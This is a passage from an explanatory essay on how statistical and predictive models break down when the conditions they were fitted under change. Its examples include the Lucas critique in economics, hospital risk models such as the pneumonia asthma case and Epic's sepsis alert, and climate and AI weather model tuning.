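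His results make the survey by Ericsson and Irons harder to interpret. If a test usually finds nothing in an economy where the critique holds, finding nothing in a real economy is weak evidence against the critique. But not all the tests they surveyed were of this type, and similar tests have found breaks in other equations, including those for the Federal Reserve's own behaviour.

Lubik and Surico (2009), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, ran a similar simulation and reached the opposite conclusion. Rudebusch had strengthened two of his early rules, because a central bank that raises interest rates by less than inflation would have made his simulated economy unstable. Lubik and Surico kept a weak early response, which allows inflation to rise just because people expect it to. In their simulations, changing the rule altered the size of the random errors as well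 as the coefficients. Once they allowed for the change in the errors, they found the critique empirically relevant.

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, found a similar weakness in the tests but drew a different lesson. He simulated a small economy of two linked variables and reversed the sign of nearly every coefficient halfway through 120 observations. The tests detected the change less than a quarter of the time, even though they were given its date. Shifts in a variable's long-run average were easy to detect, and he argued that these cause most of the spectacular failures in economic forecasting. He therefore thought the Lucas critique was unlikely to explain the failures of economic models.

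The 4% example suggests that the two explanations can overlap. Once people expect 4%, the fitted equation still predicts 2 points of extra output, but the actual figure is zero. The change in expectations therefore makes the forecasts wrong by the same amount every year, which looks exactly like a shift in an average.

Hendry also argued that sensible people in an unpredictable economy would use simple forecasting methods that don't depend on the policy in force. If everyone expects last year's inflation to continue, output depends on inflation minus last year's inflation under any policy, and the coefficients never change. Holding inflation at 4% would then raise output only in the first year. But a government could gain a point of output every year by raising inflation one point each year, and people would have to keep making the same mistake without noticing.

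Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2017), in *Evaluating Forecasts, Narratives and Policy using a Test of Invariance*, later adapted the test for use before a policy change. They proposed checking whether an equation is invariant to changes in policy by using a program to search the data for sudden steps. If earlier steps in the policy variable also disrupted the equation meant to predict its effects, there is little reason to trust that equation to predict the effects of the next step.

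### Deep parameters that drifted too

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from what they called deep parameters, such as how patient households are or how much firms can produce with given equipment. These were supposed to stay the same whatever the government did, so economists could use the models to evaluate new policies.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez tested that hope in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007). They estimated a model of this kind on American data but let some parameters change over time. The Federal Reserve's response to inflation changed, as others had found, but so did the parameters describing how firms and households set prices and wages. Those changes were correlated with inflation.

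This is probably because such models assume, for convenience, that each firm has a fixed chance every quarter of being able to change its price, so that prices adjust gradually. Real firms decide when to change their prices, and they have more reason to do so often when inflation is high. The chance of a price change therefore depends on inflation, and so on policy, just as the 0.5 did. A parameter can depend on policy even if its name in the theory suggests otherwise.

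Rudebusch noted that some of the models designed to answer the critique had failed stability tests that simpler equations passed. Economists therefore have to use data from more than one policy to check whether a parameter is deep, because how they derived the equation can't settle it. Passing the tests doesn't make the simpler equations better for choosing a policy, since the tests often miss changes.

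### The Bank of England's inflation forecasts

In May 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 2.5% at the end of that year and then return to its 2% target. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. Other central banks made similar errors. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and he reported in April 2024.

The Bernanke review attributed much of the error to large shocks that nobody could have been expected to foresee, notably the rise in energy prices. A model given the wrong energy price will forecast the wrong inflation even if every coefficient is right. Rerunning the old model with actual energy prices is one way to find out how much of the error this explains. Any remaining error comes from other inputs or from the equations. The episode is not a clean test of the Lucas critique, both because of these shocks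 and because the Bank's target stayed at 2% throughout. Wages and prices may still have begun to respond differently once high inflation became hard to ignore.

The review was more critical of the Bank's main model, COMPASS, in which households and firms look ahead much as Lucas had wanted. Staff had come to rely heavily on their own judgement to make up for the model's shortcomings. Lucas had seen forecasters do something similar with their constants half a century earlier. Such corrections can improve the next forecast while hiding that an equation has stopped working. Bernanke recommended that the Bank replace or thoroughly revamp the model, with better treatment of expectations, wages and prices, and publish alternative scenarios along with its main forecast.

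By 2026 the Bank was publishing such scenarios, and the minutes of its interest-rate meetings included a statement from each committee member. In 2024 the committee had set out three cases for how long high inflation might persist. In the first, inflation would fade as the energy shock wore off. In the second, a period of weak demand would be needed to bring it down. In the third, there had been a more lasting change in how firms and workers set prices and wages. The coefficients stay the same in the first case and change in the third, but in both, inflation would keep coming in above the forecast for the first few quarters.

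## Hospital risk models that learned the effects of treatment

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for people who don't need hospital care.

One of their methods produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, according to Caruana's *Transparent ML* (2017).

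The prediction was accurate for patients who would get the same care. An insurer could use it to estimate how many customers would die, and Caruana (2022) called a model with this pattern good for health insurers. A hospital that used it to choose whom to send home would deprive asthmatic patients of the intensive care that had kept their risk low. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received intensive care too. The asthma figure depended on how hospitals treated asthma, much as the 0.5 in the fitted inflation equation depended on the old policy.

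In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) call such a prediction a risk "under current care". A doctor deciding on a treatment would ideally know the patient's risk both with and without it. The risk under current care may be neither of these, because it comes from a mixture of patients who did and didn't get the treatment.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the 1990s project. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one data set, the neural networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted patient characteristics.

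The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on real patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the asthma weight and change it. They also knew ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, but they didn't know what else in them might need correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, for example, a neural network might have recommended sending them home.

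### A graph for each characteristic

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used an additive model, which works like this:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + g(asthma) + … + h(age, cancer) + …

Each function can be drawn as a graph and inspected. In ordinary logistic regression, every graph is a straight line, but in this model training can produce almost any shape. The model had 46 graphs for single characteristics and ten for pairs, such as age and cancer.

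The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability, so a score of −2.2 means a risk of 10%, roughly the average. If asthma contributes −0.5, an otherwise average patient with asthma scores −2.7, a risk of 6%. A doctor who knows why asthma's contribution is negative can delete it, which puts the patient back at 10%, or change it to +0.5, which gives 15%. Neither edit changes the other graphs.

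The additive model was at least as accurate as less readable ones. Its AUC on test patients was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the best of the less readable methods tested alongside it and 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so they were probably about as accurate as the additive model. In a much larger study of hospital readmission within 30 days, the additive model again matched the best alternative, but it had more than 4,000 graphs, too many for experts to check each one carefully.

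In the pneumonia graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), the old neural networks had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based method produced no rule about it. The researchers had rejected the neural networks because of the risk of hidden problems like this one.

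Another graph reflected how staff recorded heart rate. For 91% of patients the recorded heart rate was zero, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A hospital that recorded every patient's actual heart rate would give the model values that were absent from its training data.

### What editing a graph leaves behind

Readable graphs help people find the parts of a model that depend on one hospital's habits, but mainly when those parts look wrong. When a graph slopes the expected way, people can mistake the effects of those habits for biology. The risk from pneumonia rose with age, as expected, but it also jumped at around 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether the first jump came from changes in insurance at retirement and the second from doctors treating patients over 85 differently, but they could not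 rule out chance or the influence of other variables.

Even after someone finds a suspicious graph, the records may not contain the data needed to correct it. If nearly all asthmatic patients went to hospital, nobody can tell from the records how many would have died at home, so a doctor has to supply the number. The corrected model will probably also have a lower AUC on the old records, in which asthmatic patients survived more often, so anyone who judged the correction by AUC would undo it.

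The pneumonia data also recorded wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are common in people with asthma, so training may have spread the effect of these patients' intensive care over several graphs. Deleting the asthma graph would then remove only part of that effect. If developers instead drop asthma from the data and retrain the model, the other graphs can take on more of the effect, and there is no longer an asthma graph where someone could notice it. Caruana and colleagues cautioned that adding or removing variables would change the other graphs, and that none of the graphs should be read as showing causes.

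### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection.

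In an outside evaluation published in 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, well below Epic's own figures. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026), the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that his team defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

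Timing turned out to matter a great deal. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and varied which of the model's scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
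| Also before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics, before the patient met the criteria. The model predicted no better than chance before these orders, and alerts after them gave clinicians little new information.

Some of that drop occurred because sepsis is harder to predict earlier, not because the model relied on doctors' suspicions. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but ignored doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's drop reflects how much harder the earlier task was, that difficulty accounts for 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop. This split is rough because a model with an AUC close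 to 0.5 has little room to fall further.

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organizations using the same model with different workflows had published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. This is possible even with a low AUC, because an alert might still speed up care for some patients. But Kamran and colleagues cited another study that found patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

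### The revised model

These results concern the original model, which Epic has since revised. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the version Epic released in November 2022. It combines many decision trees and trains on each hospital system's own patients. Its inputs still include the medication patients receive. By August 2025, organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organizations still used the original.

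Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The revised model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its AUC was 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. So the revised model seems able to identify many patients before their doctors act, which the original could not do at Michigan.

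False alarms remain common. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get many more alerts if it used Michigan's. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using scores that early. This excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

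Some of the measured accuracy may come from the alerts. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if there were signs of organ dysfunction and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If a patient's kidneys are failing for some other reason, and an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics just in case, the study may count the patient as a case of sepsis that the model correctly predicted.

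Wong and colleagues acknowledged this risk and pointed out that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the revised model arrived. But all four systems had previously used alerts from the original model, so the comparison would miss any effect that both versions had on the records.

### Predictions that come true because doctors follow them

A prediction can also change what happens to the patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest predicted survival, which a model calculates from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

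Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for fast-growing tumours but makes no difference for slow-growing ones. The hospital trains the model on its records and then treats only patients with a predicted survival above 60%:

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survival when everyone got radiotherapy | Survival under the new rule |
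|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Deaths rise from 80 to 100. The AUC also rises, from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups now differ more and the model still ranks them in the right order. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would reveal the change, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% of them survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can stay perfectly calibrated after a hospital starts using it only if it makes no difference to outcomes, either because the new rule changes nobody's treatment or because it changes treatment only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on it.

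People usually respond to poor calibration by updating the model with recent data. The updated model predicts 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital continues to withhold their treatment. Its predictions are now exactly right and its AUC is still 0.70, but 20 more patients die than when the hospital had no model.

A useful model can also look worse after a hospital adopts it. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have heart attacks without treatment, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 25, but the AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer together. Managers who watched only the AUC might withdraw the model.

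A drop in AUC would have alerted hospitals to the asthma error, but only after patients had died because of it. If hospitals had sent asthmatic patients home, more of these supposedly low-risk patients would have died, and the model's ranking would have become less accurate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling predictions in simulations with ordinary treatment effects, but they did not document a real hospital where one had harmed patients. They noted that doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating people with small cell lung cancer. Their proofs assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and that the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic. Like the fishery where the better forecast led to a worse harvest, their example shows that an accurate model can do harm, but not how often it does so.

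### Predicting both options and testing the rule

If the model in the radiotherapy example had predicted survival with and without treatment, it would have given 70% either way for slow-growing tumours, and 50% with treatment and 30% without for fast-growing ones. The hospital could then have seen that radiotherapy helped only the patients with fast-growing tumours. Van Amsterdam's and van Geloven's teams both recommend modelling treatment explicitly in this way, but adding treatment to the model's inputs is not enough to achieve this.

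Van Geloven and colleagues demonstrate this with PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. Its inputs include whether a person takes medication for high blood pressure. For one 75-year-old woman who smokes, it gives a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15% if she takes the medication and 11% if she doesn't. The first figure is higher because people who take the medication are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, so the difference isn't a reason for her to stop. A model trained only on people who don't take the medication would give her about the same misleading 11%, because those people tended to be healthier to begin with.

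Ignoring treatment doesn't solve the problem either. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers didn't account for people in the data who started taking statins during those years. A patient's risk may therefore look low because similar people later received the drug the doctor is considering.

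To estimate both risks from ordinary records, developers need to know when patients started and stopped treatment and why doctors prescribed it. They also have to assume that the records contain every important reason for prescribing, which the data alone can't confirm. Randomized trials largely avoid this problem because they assign treatment at random. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients, so their results may not apply to everyone a doctor sees.

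A trial can also test the decision rule. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best experiment randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This evaluates the model by the results of the actions it leads to, as Edmonds and Gershenson would evaluate an adaptive model. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts the model is easier, but other treatments may have changed in the meantime.

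In such a trial of the radiotherapy example, about 100 of every 200 patients would die with the model and 80 without it, however accurate the predictions were. Researchers could not tell from the trial which part of the model was faulty, and a hospital with different treatment habits might get a different result. Wong and colleagues did not compare patient outcomes in this way, so we cannot tell from their study whether the revised sepsis model saves lives.

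## Climate models and the parameters adjusted to fit

Doctors who use a sepsis model can't easily see which of its numbers reflect one hospital's habits. Climate scientists can more easily see which numbers were adjusted to fit, because they write their own models and adjust many of the numbers by hand. A climate model is a mixture of the kind Edmonds and Gershenson described. Much of it is physics that would hold on any planet, but it also contains numbers that scientists changed until the simulated climate looked right.

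### Physical laws and cloud formulas

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers* (Schmidt, Bader and colleagues, 2017) explains that these models contain fundamental laws, such as the conservation of energy, and approximations to established theory, such as the equations of fluid motion solved box by box. They also contain parameterizations, which are rough formulas for processes that are poorly understood or too small for the boxes to capture.

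Clouds are the main example. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the typical width of a box as 25 to 300 km, which is too wide for a model to simulate individual clouds. The model may instead use the temperature and humidity in each box to estimate how much of it is cloudy.

Climate modellers mostly adjust parameters that measurements leave uncertain and that strongly affect the simulated climate. They don't adjust the strength of gravity. The rates of chemical reactions come from laboratory or field measurements, with some uncertainty. Other parameters, such as the "erosion rate" of clouds, exist only because of how someone wrote the formula and don't correspond to any well-defined physical process.

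Changing the size of a model's grid boxes helps to show which numbers are tuned. Gravity stays the same on a finer grid, but modellers at the US Department of Energy had to retune their cloud formulas when they made the boxes smaller. In a NASA model, the humidity at which clouds begin to form depends on the size of the box as well as on the air. Humidity varies less within a small box, so the threshold has to be higher.

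### Balancing the energy budget

The most common target for tuning is the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off. Each is about 240 watts per square metre, and the difference between them is only about half a watt, which warms the ocean. An error of one watt in a model's balance typically shifts its average temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C.

Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues (2012), in *Tuning the climate of a global model*, described how they closed this balance in a model from the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg. They commonly adjusted eight properties of clouds, including the rates at which rising clouds mix with the surrounding air, cloud water turns to rain, and ice crystals fall.

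Hourdin and colleagues showed how the fall speed of ice crystals affects four models that share a formula for it. Modellers first run the atmosphere alone for several years, with sea temperatures set to observed values, and compare the absorbed sunlight with the outgoing heat. If the two don't match, they adjust the fall speed. When crystals fall faster, fewer ice clouds remain, so the planet reflects less sunlight but also traps less heat. The modellers try several speeds and choose one that brings the two totals together. They then connect the ocean and check that the temperature settles near the observed one.

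The change has side effects because it alters the energy balance by different amounts at different latitudes, and those differences drive the winds. Other adjustments also have side effects, such as tuning a model to better simulate how tropical rain varies from week to week, which often makes its average climate less accurate.

The balance must be right to within a few tenths of a watt. Modellers often recalculate radiation only at some steps to save computing time, and that alone can cause an error of several watts. Some of the tuning therefore has to make up for errors elsewhere in the model. Hourdin and colleagues considered this unavoidable, and even desirable for current models, as long as the tuned values remain plausible for real clouds.

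According to *Machine learning and the quest for objectivity in climate model parameterization* (2023), the Max Planck team called its process "artisanal in character", because people both adjusted the parameters and judged the results by hand. Many combinations of parameter values could meet the target. The team compared three plausible but differently tuned versions of the model for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Tuning affected it less than the team had expected.

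### Lowering a sensitivity of 7 °C

That finding did not hold for the next version. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) report in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* that, after the team corrected some programming errors in 2013, they found the model's sensitivity had doubled from 3.5 °C to about 7 °C. Low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, disappeared quickly as the simulated world warmed.

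The older version had already warmed more than the real world did in the twentieth century, so the new one would do worse. The team did not want to put the errors back, and it had no plans to add more cooling from aerosols, the airborne particles that reflect sunlight and change clouds. So it decided to lower the model's climate sensitivity to about 3 °C, and discussed rejecting anything above 4 °C.

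Measuring the sensitivity in the usual way took weeks or months of computing, mainly because the ocean is slow to settle. As a shortcut, the team ran only the atmosphere, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer everywhere. The difference gave the feedback, meaning how much more energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. They then calculated:

new sensitivity ≈ old sensitivity × old feedback / new feedback

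The feedback in the corrected version was about half as strong as in the old one, which doubled the estimated climate sensitivity from 3.5 °C to about 7 °C. The two runs could finish overnight, so the team could check the sensitivity after every change.

The most effective change was making shallow clouds mix much more with the air around them. With little mixing, nearly all the low cloud was in the bottom kilometre of the atmosphere, a layer that dries out in a warmer climate. More mixing left moisture higher up, where cloud increased with warming and offset some of the loss below.

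Other changes then pushed the sensitivity back up to nearly 5 °C. The team found which parameters were responsible and reset them, but the resulting model had sea ice that was too thin and too little rain on tropical land. Fixing these problems conflicted with lowering the sensitivity. Adding ice to the clouds lowered it, because cloud ice turns to liquid as the climate warms, and liquid reflects more sunlight. But icier clouds also let more summer sunlight reach the Arctic, which thinned the sea ice. Changing the humidity at which clouds form could bring more rain to tropical land, for reasons the team did not understand, but it raised the sensitivity. The team eventually reached an acceptable compromise by also adjusting the low cloud sheets over the ocean, and the final sensitivity was about 2.8 °C.

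Because the team could compare the simulated clouds before and after a change, they could explain why mixing mattered, which Thompson could not fully do for his circuit.

### A match the modellers were looking for

Mauritsen and Roeckner compared the finished model with recorded temperatures, using 100 simulations that differed only in their natural variations, and found an excellent match. This mainly shows that the tuning worked. They had changed the 7 °C version because it would not have matched the record, and they would probably have kept adjusting the model if the next version had failed too. The match would be good evidence that the model responds correctly to greenhouse gases if they had never considered the temperature record while building it, because the model could then easily have failed the test.

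The match still has some value as evidence, because the team did not fit the model to the temperatures year by year. They chose a sensitivity of 3 °C from experience, without calculating which value would match best, so the result partly tests that judgement. A model that failed to match the record would also be suspect. Mauritsen and Roeckner call a reasonable match necessary but insufficient for trusting projections.

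Stronger evidence would have to come from observations not used in the tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggested simulating climates such as the last ice age, for which scientists have indirect evidence of temperatures. That evidence would be independent of the tuning only if nobody had already used it to choose between versions of the model.

### Two wrong numbers and a right total

A model can match the record because two of its errors cancel. For gradual warming, a simplified version of a formula that Hourdin and colleagues give is:

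warming = (greenhouse heating − aerosol cooling) / (feedback + ocean uptake)

Heating and cooling are in watts per square metre. Feedback is how many of those watts go to space for each degree of warming, and ocean uptake is how many go into the deep ocean for each degree.

Suppose that in the real climate aerosol cooling is 1.0, feedback is 1.2 and ocean uptake is 0.8. A model has the right ocean uptake, but its aerosol cooling is 1.6 and its feedback is only 0.6. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts, so the eventual warming is 4 / 1.2, or 3.3 °C, in the real climate and 6.7 °C in the model. With invented values for greenhouse heating, the formula gives:

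| Period | Greenhouse heating | Real warming | Warming in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s, aerosols already at full strength | 1.5 | 0.25 °C | −0.1 °C |
| Present | 3 | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Future, same aerosols | 6 | 2.5 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Future, no aerosols | 6 | 3.0 °C | 4.3 °C |

The model matches present warming exactly because its errors cancel, so a comparison with present warming alone would not reveal them. The errors stop cancelling when greenhouse heating grows and aerosol cooling does not. Comparing the model with the 1970s also reveals them, because aerosol cooling was then large compared with greenhouse heating.

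Mauritsen and Roeckner did a more realistic version of this calculation. With a sensitivity of 7 °C and nothing else changed, their simplified model warmed about 0.5 °C more than the real world had. Raising the peak aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts corrected the total warming but made the period from the 1960s to the early 2000s too cold. They saw the same pattern in several recent climate models with high sensitivity.

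The planet's rate of heat gain also could not be used to distinguish the two versions. For 2011, the model gave 0.76 watts per square metre with the standard settings and 0.80 with high sensitivity and strong aerosols. Both are within the uncertainty of the observed figure, 0.71 ± 0.10, which covers a slightly different period. The timing of the warming is not conclusive either, because a third quantity, which describes how the uneven pattern of ocean warming affects heat loss, could reduce the warming and still leave its timing realistic.

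*Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model* reports that another model, ICON, could produce a reasonable energy balance with its default settings only if the planet absorbed too much sunlight and also gave off too much heat. Checking the two amounts separately revealed these errors, which offset each other in the overall balance. The model also had too little cloud.

Measuring a process directly can also show that a parameter's tuned value doesn't match observations. In a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in Princeton, aerosols cooled the climate too much over the twentieth century. Letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size made the warming more realistic, but the size needed was below what observations supported. Schmidt and colleagues note that the smaller size may partly compensate for variations within each grid box that the model can't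 represent, and that other errors in the treatment of aerosols may also be involved.

Cancelling errors make models harder to improve. If modellers replace a faulty formula with a better one, the error that used to balance it remains and the simulated climate may get worse, just as the house with the tuned controller became too hot when the weak heater was repaired. *A Caveat Note on Tuning in the Development of Coupled Climate Models* therefore recommends considering flux correction, which adds or removes energy directly to keep the model near the observed climate. This does not fix the physics either, but it keeps the correction separate and visible. The recommendation is based on experiments with a much simpler climate model, which the paper calls a pilot study.

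### What modelling centres adjust and disclose

In 2014, Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres, and 22 reported adjusting parameters to get properties such as the energy balance right. The energy balance was the most important target, and 70% of the centres called it decisive. They most often adjusted the parameters for clouds and convection. In developing their models, 35% rated the record of twentieth-century warming very important or decisive, while 30% would not consider it at all.

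Until then, centres had disclosed little of this, and the international project that compares climate models had not required them to describe their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues thought that many modellers saw tuning as tinkering unworthy of the scientific literature, and that some may have feared giving arguments to people who reject climate projections. They asked centres to record their tuning targets, whether they had used past warming, and any parameter they had pushed to its limit. They also suggested releasing pairs of models that differ only in their tuning, to show how much a projection depends on it. Gavin Schmidt wrote in *Tuning in to climate models* that by 2016 modelling groups were making significant efforts to be more open.

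Decades earlier, other modellers had largely dismissed the *Limits to Growth* model, with its tuned curves, as lacking rigour. Edmonds and Gershenson think this was somewhat unfair, because the alternatives were no better.

Records of how models were tuned matter because a match with past warming can mean different things for different models. Of the six US centres that Schmidt and colleagues studied, NASA's Goddard Institute did not tune for sensitivity or past warming. GFDL rejected versions in which the total heating was too small relative to the sensitivity. The Department of Energy adjusted the effect of aerosols on clouds if it seemed inconsistent with past warming. If researchers give more weight to models that match the temperature record, they may favour those whose developers aimed for that match, and these models do not necessarily have better physics.

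Even a complete record would not settle what happened across a group of models. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl found that more sensitive models tended to have less total heating, so the models simulated similar past warming. Hourdin and colleagues thought this could mean that some modellers had tuned their models to match past warming, perhaps without intending to. Schmidt and colleagues were more doubtful, because the correlation between sensitivity and aerosol cooling was weak, and models that match past warming must combine higher sensitivity with stronger aerosol cooling even if nobody tuned them to do so.

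Modellers also choose which versions to release. Mauritsen and Roeckner noticed that earlier collections contained fewer models with very high sensitivity than they would expect if development choices varied at random. This may be chance, or modelling centres may have discarded such versions, as Mauritsen and Roeckner's own team did with the 7 °C version.

Tuning can also reflect where a model's users live. Australian scientists adapted a British atmosphere model to reduce errors in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere, which may have worsened its performance over Britain.

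### Forecasting storms stronger than any in the training data

Modellers can also train a neural network to predict the weather directly from past weather. Apart from a few built-in constraints, such a network has no separate physics, and it learns nearly all of its parameters in training. A list of tuned parameters would include almost every parameter, so researchers instead withhold some of the data and test what the network can do without it.

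In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a network called FourCastNet, including one on all the data and one without any cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. They then tested the versions on Category 5 storms. All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained only on weaker storms could not accurately forecast the strongest ones, a failure that its overall score did not reveal.

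Other versions were trained without strong cyclones from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, so the network could partly transfer what it learned from strong storms in one ocean to those in another, though it could not do so from weak storms to strong ones. Some of the same researchers later studied Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 and attributed a learned model's successful forecast to similar storms elsewhere in its training data.

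Other learned models have shown weaknesses in predicting rare events. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that a network called Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly. In 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that a physics-based model also beat several learned ones at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

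Newer networks are much better at predicting where storms go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one with the physics-based system of the European weather centre, ECMWF, on 41 storms from 2025. FGN, from Google DeepMind, predicted a storm's location better than ECMWF's system for about 90% of the storms, and GenCast, another learned model, did so for 78%. Both models' advantage over ECMWF's system was also larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect if they worked only in ordinary weather.

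But both tended to make the strongest winds too weak, perhaps partly because of their training data. The networks learned first from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and then from more detailed data with stronger winds. Their storms were still about as strong as those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues interpret this as a lingering influence of ERA5, although they did not isolate the effect of the second round of training.

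These results are encouraging for forecasters, but they don't overturn those of Sun and colleagues. Nobody had removed strong cyclones from the training data of FGN or GenCast, so the 2025 storms did not test whether either network could forecast a kind of storm absent from that data.

### Learned models in a warmer climate

Climate projections always involve conditions outside the record. One response is a hybrid model such as NeuralGCM, which solves the equations of fluid motion in the usual way and uses a neural network only for clouds and other small-scale processes. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes earlier tests in which researchers warmed the simulated sea evenly. NeuralGCM reproduced several well-established changes with 1 or 2 °C of warming, but at 4 °C it diverged from what physics-based models had led researchers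 to expect.

The Max Planck team estimated their model's sensitivity overnight by warming the sea by the same 4 °C, so a hybrid that is unreliable under that warming could not yet replace a conventional model for this purpose. A separate study of 2 °C of warming concluded that the fluid equations played an important part in keeping NeuralGCM's response realistic, which suggests that the physical part transferred better than the learned one. However, the earlier tests used only one simulation for each condition, so natural variability could account for some of the differences. Nobody has observed a world with seas 4 °C warmer, so the comparison is with other models, whose clouds people have also tuned.

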